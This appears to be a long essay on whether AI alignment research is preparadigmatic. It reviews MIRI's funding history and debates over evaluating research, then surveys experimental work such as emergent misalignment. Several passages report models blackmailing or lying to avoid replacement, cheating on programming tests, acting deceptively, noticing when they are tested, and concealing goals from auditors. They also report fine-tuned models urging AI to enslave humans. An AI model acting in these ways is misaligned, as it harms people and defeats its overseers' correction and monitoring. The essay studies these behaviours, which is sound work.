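Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reasoning, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. (A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was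 unfair, because anyone who left a bright student alone with AI safety for that long would be delighted to get results like MIRI's.)

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its own assessment and thought the field needed more researchers and more variety. It also wanted to recognise the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review and MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem.

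### MIRI's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered the reviewers point by point and accepted many of their criticisms. One reviewer had found problems in a proof, and a MIRI researcher posted clarifications. Another wrote that the same paper added very little to what people already knew, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

He argued that two of the papers were interesting mainly because of how they related to each other. One gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be 3 as 5, even if they have proved nothing about how often each digit occurs. The simple methods for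 doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

The reviewers could therefore check whether a proof was correct and judge how hard a result had been to obtain, but they couldn't settle whether MIRI had chosen the right problems. Soares thought this disagreement came largely from two others. He was more pessimistic about aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. He said the choice of problems depended on "inchoate mathematical intuitions", which were very hard to pass on. He hoped people could judge these intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving such problems or failing to.

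Yudkowsky had set out his own standard before the review, in an email that Soares reproduced. He thought progress in AI safety mainly looked like progress in conceptual clarity. His example was an AI system with an off switch. People start by joking that holding the switch might be dangerous, and they make progress when they see that nobody knows how to make the system indifferent to whether someone presses it. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for doing this failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because anyone who knew about it would know there was a problem to solve. He expected the solutions that mattered to have very simple cores, so that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that," and he took complicated proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

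MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, an unimpressed reviewer was weak evidence. Suppose MIRI had a 50 per cent chance of having made substantial progress, and reviewers would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if it had and 90 per cent of the time if it hadn't. After an unimpressed review, the chance that it had made substantial progress would be

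0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

But the successful prediction was no evidence for MIRI either, since a group that had achieved nothing could have made it too. A useful test is one that a successful group would probably pass and an unsuccessful one would probably fail. Soares had set MIRI such a test in 2015, which was to develop a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, meaning a theory like AIXI for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. He called this goal very ambitious, and MIRI did not announce such a theory by 2020.

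### The later grants

Open Philanthropy had planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. It expected that renewing its support then would require a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for MIRI's theoretical research, impressive results from the machine-learning research MIRI had recently begun, or some other new benefit. It increased its support before the two years were up, granting MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017.

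The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in that field considered outstanding. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted this as a sign that the funder now thought better of its technical work. Open Philanthropy's own account, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), was more guarded. Given its advisers' opinions and arguments, the funder was still sceptical, on balance, of the value of MIRI's research. But it was now much more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

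A funder who wants variety can reasonably use that standard, but it is very easy to meet. A research programme can go many years without solving anything and still have a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and its distance from other people's work counts in its favour. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and lost. The two sides had at least agreed on how to settle the bet, though the test was a funder's opinion of the research.

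A committee set the amount of the next grant, $2,652,500 in 2019, by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages much as before. In 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750. The four grants came to about $14.6 million, and MIRI received about 97 per cent of that after the critical review.

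Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the grants that people also give when they call the field preparadigmatic, such as the shortage of qualified judges and the value of unusual approaches. It did not use the label itself to justify the grants. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a funder accepts that reasoning than of the label's effect.

### MIRI's own verdict

In 2022 a MIRI employee wrote on the Alignment Forum that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. They knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on themselves or to make MIRI's main priority. The employee later explained that they did not think the research had produced nothing. They thought it was progressing too slowly to matter before AGI arrived, and some MIRI researchers were still working on it. (Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had checked this explanation.)

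This shows that people can evaluate at least the pace of preparadigmatic research. They need some idea of how far the work has to go and how much time is left, but they don't need the whole field to agree. Outsiders had also made a fairly good start on such an evaluation six years earlier, when Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, and MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI too soon for their own research to help.

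The two verdicts were still based on different standards. Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, whereas MIRI's leaders gave up mainly because they expected to run out of time. If they had expected AGI in the next century, they might have called the same results promising. MIRI also hadn't become more willing to accept other people's research after giving up on its own. According to the employee, it thought almost everyone else in the field was working on ideas that seemed more likely to succeed but wouldn't help in the situation people would actually face.

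MIRI's verdict also counts against the charge that researchers use the claim to avoid admitting failure. MIRI's leaders worked on problems that few outsiders felt able to judge, and they could probably have kept asking for patience. But they reached their verdict after most of the money had arrived, so funders could not have used it to decide whether to pay for the research.

### The case for patience

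Early work in a science can look unproductive even when it later leads to a discovery. In 1740, a funder who judged theories of electricity by how well they explained attraction and repulsion would have had little reason to support the fluid theorists, whose work soon led to the Leyden jar.

Standards that a field adopts too early also favour whatever is easy to measure. If funders pay for better behaviour in today's models, researchers will probably produce it, but they will have less reason to study whether that behaviour would persist in much more capable systems, which is harder to measure and may matter more.

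One essay on the alignment forums compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Doctors in that position could not collect data about the disease or try drugs on patients. Alignment researchers can experiment on current models, but they have to argue that the results apply to systems nobody has built. The essay argues that they should still borrow methods from science and engineering, but that these methods lose much of their usual reliability. It also raises the concern that people overrate research because it looks like ordinary science, and dismiss other research because its methods look strange.

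He finds some of those stranger methods in theoretical computer science. For example, computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints, can take exponentially long in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by making small random changes to each input and averaging the algorithm's running time. The hard inputs are so rare and isolated that a small change usually turns them into easy ones.

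The essay interprets Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking in a similar way. Turner and his colleagues considered every version of an AI system's goal that they could make by swapping the situations it rewards. They proved that, if the environment has certain symmetries, most of these versions give the system a reason to seek power. Goals that don't are rare. The proof doesn't show that developers will pick a dangerous goal, because they don't pick goals at random. A critic could argue that developers aim for the rare safe goals, or that they choose from a smaller set in which safe goals are more common.

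People from any school can make either criticism, because the essay makes clear what kind of argument Turner is making. This is a good defence of unusual methods, but it doesn't exempt them from evaluation. The essay calls for researchers to state their methods explicitly so that others can examine them.

### Who decides what counts as progress?

The two participants in the LessWrong dialogue about paradigms disagreed about whether a community could get better at recognising progress. One of them thought researchers needed ways to evaluate one another's work as well as share it. He called the way they already do this "eigen-evaluation". People consider someone a good researcher if other good researchers do, much as Google's PageRank ranks a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it. He suggested a research journal with editors, longer exchanges of argument and counterargument, and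 a system for requesting reviews that take 10 to 15 hours.

The other participant feared that any explicit score would be easy to manipulate, and that people would follow the crowd instead of making up their own minds. A small example shows how serious this could be. Suppose there are two schools, X and Y, and each has a share of the field's total standing, x and y. Members of X give 90 per cent of their approval to their own school and 10 per cent to Y. Members of Y are more generous, and give 80 per cent to their own school and 20 per cent to X. If approval counts in proportion to the standing of the person who gives it, the shares settle where

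x = 0.9x + 0.2y and x + y = 1

so x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. School X ends up with twice the standing of school Y, although nothing in the calculation depends on whose results are correct. It gains only because its members approve of outsiders less often. If people judge research this way, those who reject every other framework may benefit from doing so.

The first participant also recognised this danger. He expected that, without enough pressure from building things that either work or don't, popularity would distort people's judgments of alignment research. He hoped that more explicit argument would help. He also pointed out that research communities always rely on people's judgment to some extent, because they cannot consult reality directly.

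In another discussion, a commenter argued that if alignment is preparadigmatic, people will almost certainly throw out more than 80 per cent of its intellectual output at some point, so outsiders have little reason to study it in detail. The commenter thought that calling a field preparadigmatic should lower its credibility, so the label may offer little protection from outside criticism.

The 80 per cent figure is only a guess, and people can learn from work they later abandon. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that evaluation is pointless. Suppose 20 out of 100 papers have lasting value, and a reviewer classifies 70 per cent of each kind correctly. The reviewer would approve 14 of the valuable papers and 24 of the others, so 37 per cent of the approved papers would have lasting value, compared with 20 per cent of all papers. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the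 share among approved papers would also be 20 per cent. So if reviewers can do better than chance, a high failure rate is a good reason to evaluate research, but also a reason not to put much trust in any single approval.

### Would new standards help?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes eight principles for alignment research. They include publishing data and code, reporting failures, matching claims to the evidence, and having independent researchers try to break important safety claims. Reviewers give a paper 0, 1 or 2 points for each principle. The requirements increase with the stakes. Almost all of them apply to research used to justify deploying an AI system, while early conceptual work only has to label its conjectures, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.

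Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, who proposed the principles, first examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. If the true share of papers with such a check is p, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval he used is

p = 1.96² / (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 0.28

so the practice could still be fairly common in the field as a whole. Navaie also assessed all ten papers himself, and says that the figures are only indicative. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously.

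He then scored eight influential papers, none of which kept the kind of structured list of uncertainties he recommends. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also says that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the scores it reports average 0.75 for papers on training models with human preferences and 1 for the interpretability and robustness papers. Only the papers on testing models for unsafe behaviour averaged zero.

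Neither sample had a category for conceptual research like MIRI's. MIRI could probably have met Navaie's requirements for early conceptual work in 2016, but its reviewers would still have disagreed about whether its problems mattered. The requirements might have clarified the disagreement, for example by getting MIRI to list its assumptions about how people would build advanced AI. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests why rules modelled on experiments may not be enough. It argues that alignment depends more on conceptual and epistemic rigour than on the operational rigour that currently favours progress towards general intelligence. For instance, someone has to choose a normative framework that defines unacceptable behaviour before developers can test whether a system avoids it.

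Paying people to look for mistakes is more promising. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims. He would also choose some claims by lottery, so that laboratories couldn't avoid scrutiny of their most important ones. Critics of conceptual research could look for gaps in proofs, as the reviewer did in 2016, or for cases where a definition gives an absurd answer. This would remove some bad answers to a problem, though it wouldn't settle whether the problem is worth solving.

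Adding more reviewers will not help much if they all make the same mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed. Suppose each of n reviewers makes a shared error b and also an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error of their average judgment is

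b² + σ²/n

Adding reviewers reduces the error from their individual differences (σ²/n) but not the error they share (b²). To reduce the shared error, a funder would need reviewers who make different assumptions, preferably from different schools of thought.

Researchers could also test their judgment, as a reader of the LessWrong dialogue suggested, by taking old results that people now consider progress and checking how highly people rated them at first. If early votes and citations didn't predict later judgments, funders would know to ignore them. The test would take little effort, though it would be weaker if people had kept the same biases throughout.

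The simplest remedy is for researchers to say in advance what they expect to achieve, as Soares did with AIXI. In Wentworth's version of Hamming's question, applicants say which problems matter and how they will solve them. A funder could also ask what they expect to have by the end of the grant. Someone who misses that goal may still deserve more money, but would have to explain what went wrong. If the goal is to solve a problem that rival schools also care about, people outside the researcher's school can help judge the result.

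### When is the claim a fair answer?

The claim reasonably explains why nobody can rank all the alignment agendas on one scale, and why a proof can impress one school but not another. It can also justify giving conceptual researchers more time, without counting their papers or demanding benchmark results. A funder who accepts it should expect competent reviewers to disagree about which problems matter.

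People can judge whether a proof is correct, or whether a researcher has reached a goal they set for themselves, without a paradigm, so calling alignment preparadigmatic is not a fair answer to someone who asks either question. The claim also does not show that slow progress is acceptable. Progress may be slow because a problem is hard and the field lacks a paradigm, or because the approach leads nowhere, and a funder needs other evidence to tell which. Even a good explanation for slow progress does not give researchers more time if powerful AI is coming soon.

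People who say alignment is preparadigmatic have to apply that claim to everyone's work. If a lack of shared standards prevents outsiders from judging one agenda, it also prevents that agenda's supporters from dismissing others. Researchers who think most of the field is working on the wrong problems are already using some standard, and they should be able to state it and explain how well their own work meets it.

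## Has alignment outgrown the label now that most of its research is experimental?

Experimental alignment research has largely outgrown the label "preparadigmatic". The people who run experiments on language models share problems, methods and data, and build on one another's results. But they disagree with the field's pessimists about what those results imply for much more capable systems, so the label still fits alignment as a whole.

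In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes the change as a "partial paradigm shift" towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach, beginning around the time of OpenAI's founding. He traces much of the reasoning to Christiano, who argued that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers could start working on alignment using existing machine learning. Ngo thinks events have supported this view of how AI would develop. He still calls the result a failed paradigm, which is different from saying that the field has no paradigm.

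### How Leike and Hubinger read the evidence

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic makes a detailed case that the field has progressed, though he doesn't use Kuhn's vocabulary. In early 2025 he was worried because developers were relying much more on reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied, or blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about the danger, which he says hasn't held up well. By January 2026 he thought there was solid evidence that developers could manage these problems while scaling up reinforcement learning.

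Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. A second AI model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and Leike put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a par with Anthropic's best. Fairly simple additions to the training data and rewards reduced agentic misalignment (harmful actions, such as blackmail, by a model working on its own) to almost nothing.

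Models might behave well in these audits only because they recognise that someone is testing them. Anthropic found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed it. The final model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike concluded that noticing tests had some effect but explained little of the improvement, though he couldn't say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

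He also lists areas in which researchers have made progress measurable. In several of them they use a figure called performance gap recovered, which shows how well a strong model learns from a weak supervisor:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak supervisor's score on a task, s is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and a is its score after training on the weak supervisor's answers. If w is 60 per cent, s is 80 per cent and a is 75 per cent, the strong model has recovered three-quarters of the gap between w and s. Different groups can compute this figure and compare methods, but they need the correct answers to find s, so they can't compute it for a task that nobody knows how to check.

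Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He acknowledges that alignment beyond that point, which he calls the hard problem, is unsolved. His team spent a good part of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear criteria for success, and made little progress.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, had been less hopeful two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, and he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over those of a median human. But he uses a scale by Chris Olah on which alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or harder. He thinks developers' achievements so far are at the steam-engine level and provide little evidence that alignment won't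 be as hard as Apollo.

In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways that models might become misaligned, and gave each a probability of being a catastrophic problem. Training on text alone might produce a misaligned model (5 to 10 per cent). Reinforcement learning might accidentally select a misaligned persona, one of the many characters a model can imitate (10 to 15 per cent). Extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, might produce an agent that seeks power and pretends to be aligned (20 to 25 per cent). By late 2025 he had lowered the first figure to between 1 and 5 per cent. Developers had seen the second problem, but only in models whose misalignment could be detected, often from their written reasoning. They had hardly seen the third, because they had done so little training of that kind.

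Leike and Hubinger agree on most of the facts, including that the difficult part of alignment starts when people can no longer check a model's work. They disagree about what success with reinforcement learning shows. Leike was afraid that scaling it up would produce deceptive agents, and he was reassured when developers kept the problem under control. Hubinger thinks the training that worries him most has barely begun.

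### Normal science can leave a problem unsolved

Both essays are about how close people are to solving alignment, which is a separate question from whether the field has normal science. Cancer researchers share methods, agree on which small problems to work on and judge trials in a common way, although Kuhn used a cure for cancer as his example of a problem that may have no solution. Similarly, alignment researchers could become very good at measuring and correcting the behaviour of current models without learning how to align a superintelligent one. People can also solve a practical problem before they have a shared theory, as the builders of early steam engines did.

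Leike makes part of this point himself when he says that a solvable problem isn't necessarily solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him alongside the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. That forecast is about effort as much as science, so someone could accept it whether or not they thought the field had a paradigm.

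### Emergent misalignment as a test case

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure code as the answers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the paper's publication in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

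As a control, Betley's team trained another model on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore couldn't explain the effect, and what the code implied about its author's intentions seemed to matter.

According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley's team had a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps nonsensical answers from counting as misaligned. Nadaf also points out that the 20 per cent figure is for eight selected questions. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

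In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated questions in each domain and gave every question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

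Wang and colleagues then ruled out some simple explanations. Models without safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, also became misaligned, so the effect did not depend on undoing that training. To test whether the models were just copying details from the bad answers, the team used reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer it writes itself. Rewarding bad answers still produced broad misalignment. The team suggested that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

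To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a form of the sparse dictionary learning that Sharkey helped to introduce. They compared how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then changed the model's activations x by adding a multiple of each feature's direction d:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α weakens it. Ten features had the most control over misalignment. Strengthening one that the team called a "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This feature was active in every misaligned model the team examined. Further training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

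### Rival explanations and awkward results

By 2026 researchers were asking why training a model on bad answers in one narrow subject makes it misbehave in so many others. Nadaf compares two explanations. One is that the model treats the bad answers as evidence about what sort of author it is supposed to be, which affects what it writes on every subject. The other is that training happens to change parts of the model that also serve other purposes, so the wider misbehaviour is a side effect. They make different predictions. For instance, if a fixed number of bad examples comes from several subjects instead of one, the first explanation predicts more broad misalignment, because the evidence about the author is more varied.

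Nadaf tested them on a model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet had any harmful fine-tuning. He gave it the same text twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Since the words were identical, any difference in the activations reflected who the model took the speaker to be. He repeated this in four subjects and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length one, he could remove them from the activations with

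x′ = x − VVᵀx

When he did this throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When he added the persona directions to the original model, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Spreading the bad examples over four subjects also increased the misalignment, as the first explanation predicted. But Nadaf's results counted against one version of that explanation, which implied that moving the model along these directions would barely disturb what it had learned in its original training. He found that doing so was unusually disruptive.

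Nadaf's remedy also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so developers who wanted to keep that behaviour couldn't use it. He didn't reproduce the control that had made the original result so striking. When the judge model rated freely written answers, his models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the security-course version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The expected difference appeared in the first step of training, but it was small. Nadaf worked alone and used one model, so the control may fail only in models of that size or type.

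Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four models whose parameters are public. They too found features linked to deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that users invent to get around a model's rules), and strengthening one of these features made an aligned model misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and found that it was full of villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Wang and colleagues had also found that data written by people had a weaker and less consistent effect. This suggests that the form of the training data is part of the cause of misalignment.

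*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning may both move a model towards a bad character and damage its ability to keep characters distinct and stable. To separate the two effects, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in different characters as it did before. If the model still became misaligned, the shift towards a bad character could happen without that damage.

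This is recognisable puzzle-solving. Researchers with different employers and models study the same effect using versions of the same tests, and they can say in advance which result would count against which explanation. A failed replication is a problem for all of them. They don't first have to argue about whether the question belongs to alignment or how to answer it. Their measurements are still rough, however. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than Betley's team, and Nadaf used a different judge model and warned against comparing rates even between his own sets of experiments.

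### The five tests in 2026

Experimental alignment research meets the test of having agreed problems. Leike and Hubinger both want work on scalable oversight, on automating alignment research, and on control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do). Researchers also have good reason to expect that they can find out why emergent misalignment happens, because the models exist and anyone with enough computing power can experiment on them. They don't have the same reason to expect an answer to Leike's hard problem.

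The field also has something close to exemplars. Betley's experiment gave other groups a pattern to follow. They train a model on a narrow task, test it broadly, find out what changed inside it and try to reverse the change. But Kuhn's exemplars were solved problems, and nobody has fully explained emergent misalignment. It is more like the Leyden jar before Franklin explained it, when many people could produce the jar's effect and every theory of electricity had to account for it.

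Standards are the weak point in the case that alignment has outgrown the label. Experimentalists have common measures for present models, and developers act on some of the results. According to Leike, early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which the company mitigated before release. But a test that can expose a problem may not show that a model is free of it. Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect, and Hubinger expects behavioural tests to become less reliable as models get better at noticing that they are being tested.

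Some measures also don't separate alignment from usefulness. Ngo gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's judgments of its answers. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. Alignment researchers could count this as a success, but so could anyone who wanted a better product. Ngo argues that the methods behind InstructGPT helped make ChatGPT possible. He thinks the distinction between alignment research and research on making AI more capable has lost most of its meaning.

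The evidence that researchers build on each other's work is much better. Betley's team adapted its coding data from an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive models. Wang's team used Betley's questions and an interpretability tool. Other researchers then published a set of misaligned models for anyone to study, and Nadaf used those along with Betley's data. Soares's 2023 complaint that alignment researchers didn't speed one another up was about people who each had their own theory of the problem. These groups can use each other's data and models without sharing a theory.

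Many experimentalists learned machine learning at university, and some then joined programmes such as MATS (formerly SERI MATS). They learn how to fine-tune and test a model, but they may learn less about why anyone worried about alignment. In a 2026 discussion of Ngo's essay, one commenter doubted that the average MATS participant knew the main arguments about existential risk well. If the commenter is right, that is bad news for people who think those arguments should guide research, but Kuhn would expect it of a maturing science, whose students learn to solve its problems without going over its foundations.

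### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth had once hoped that alignment would become paradigmatic and then progress faster. He gave up that hope in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), which he called a postmortem. He allowed that some sort of paradigm had begun to form, but thought it was forming around the wrong problems. He compared most researchers to a drunk who has lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

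Wentworth explained this partly by selection, which can happen without anyone deciding that one problem matters more than another. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another subject. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

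This selection effect could be strong. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second get enough results to continue. After three years, about 3 people are still working on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, so easy problems occupy nearly 90 per cent of those who remain. As Wentworth acknowledged, the result would be the same if the easy problems were the important ones. So although selection can explain how a field might go wrong, it isn't enough to show that alignment research has done so.

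He thought companies had made a similar choice. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first will prefer a safety expert whose views allow it over one who says it will end in disaster. Wentworth also suspected that individuals avoid hard problems. In his example, Carol notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving them without reliable feedback. She briefly wonders how to manage without that feedback, can't see where to begin, and goes back to something easier. She can then tell herself that the easier work will help a bit, or that future AI systems will deal with the rest.

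His remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He said he wouldn't try to prove that most researchers were looking in the wrong place, and referred readers to other essays for that. One later reviewer complained that he blamed a difference in taste on other people's mental failings, that much of what he called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS participants. Another found much of the essay insightful but thought people could do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

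Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also think the field's choice of problems doesn't match its stated purpose. They distinguish the concept of AI safety that researchers think they use from the one they apply. Many researchers would say that AI safety aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but in practice they often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat the subject as a branch of safety engineering. Work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation then seems marginal, although it clearly fits the stated definition.

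Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to be broader, whereas Wentworth wants more of it to concentrate on a few very hard problems, so satisfying one would do little for the other. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument weakens the evidence that the field has agreed on its problems, because a group can reach agreement partly by leaving out people who would have chosen different ones. The electricians Kuhn describes did this when they excluded the few who rejected Franklin's theory.

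### The experimentalists' reply

One researcher answered Wentworth with an analogy from AI. Making neural networks larger turned out to be a large part of how AI advanced towards real intelligence, though for years some linguists and computer scientists had said that the networks were only matching patterns and that enlarging them was no progress. These critics had a point, since the networks often failed at simple reasoning. Most AI papers contributed nothing to the advance, and some of the most important ones got little attention when they appeared. A field can therefore make rapid progress on a hard problem while producing a lot of useless work and rewarding the wrong work.

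The analogy shows that researchers can make progress without attacking the hardest part first, but not that alignment researchers are doing so. People who built larger networks could eventually see that the approach worked, because the networks wrote better text and solved more problems. But an alignment method that fails by teaching a system to hide its goals may produce the same good behaviour as one that succeeds.

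In that exchange, Wentworth conceded that interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. So he doesn't object to experiments as such, but he dismissed most of the other experimental programmes, including the study of how models generalise, as basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people. Emergent misalignment is part of the work on generalisation, so it is not yet a result that every major school considers important. It has impressed at least one critic of the mainstream. Ngo has praised the work of Owain Evans, a senior member of the team that discovered it, for trying to understand surprising phenomena instead of asking only what will work in the short term.

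Hubinger replies that researchers can make the hard problems possible to study by building model organisms, which are models they deliberately make misaligned. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether a test detects the problem or a remedy removes it. They can then apply what they learn to systems whose alignment they can't check.

Some of this practice has already turned a curious result into something developers can use, though the example is modest. Hubinger credits model organisms with showing the importance of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that some bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. The idea resembles Betley's security-course control, where giving a harmless reason for the code removed most of the effect.

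### Will the results carry over?

Most of this dispute depends on whether results on present models will hold for much more capable ones. If they do, alignment is becoming an ordinary experimental science, and the tractable work that Wentworth compares to searching under a streetlight addresses at least part of the real problem. Otherwise, researchers may have a working paradigm for a different problem from the one they set out to solve.

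Success so far supports the first view only to the extent that the second view predicted failure. Suppose someone starts with even odds between the two views, and today's methods were 90 per cent likely to succeed on today's models if the first view is right. If they were 80 per cent likely to succeed under the second view, their success raises the probability of the first view only from 50 to 53 per cent. If they were just 40 per cent likely to succeed under the second view, the probability rises to 69 per cent. Hubinger's position is closer to the first calculation, because he expects early success even if alignment is very hard. Leike's is closer to the second, because he had seriously expected trouble in 2025.

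Emergent misalignment shows why the question is difficult. The personas researchers have found are crude, and a model that recommends bank robbery is easy to catch. Hubinger argues that training may favour different personas as models become more capable. A weak model that imitates a superintelligent AI does it badly and earns little reward, so training selects characters closer to the AIs of fiction. A more capable model might imitate a superintelligent AI well, and a misaligned version of that character would avoid giving itself away by praising dictators. Experiments on the crude personas might then reveal little about the dangerous ones.

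Researchers can test parts of this. They could use results from one generation of models to predict how the next will behave, and publish the predictions before anyone trains it. They could plant hidden goals in increasingly capable models and ask auditors who don't know the goals to find them. They could also train model organisms on the kind of long tasks that worry Hubinger. He thinks this is only now becoming possible. The experimentalists would have a much stronger case if the predictions were accurate, auditors kept finding the goals even in models that outperformed them, and remedies developed on older models also worked on the new organisms.

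Wentworth's view would gain support if each generation needed new remedies for problems that nobody had predicted, or if auditors did worse as models improved. The clearest evidence would be a model that passed every behavioural test while interpretability tools, or its later conduct, showed that it had been concealing its goals. Opus 4 offers a little support to both sides. Anthropic found the deception in early versions and mitigated most of it before release, but a newer model had set the record for deception.

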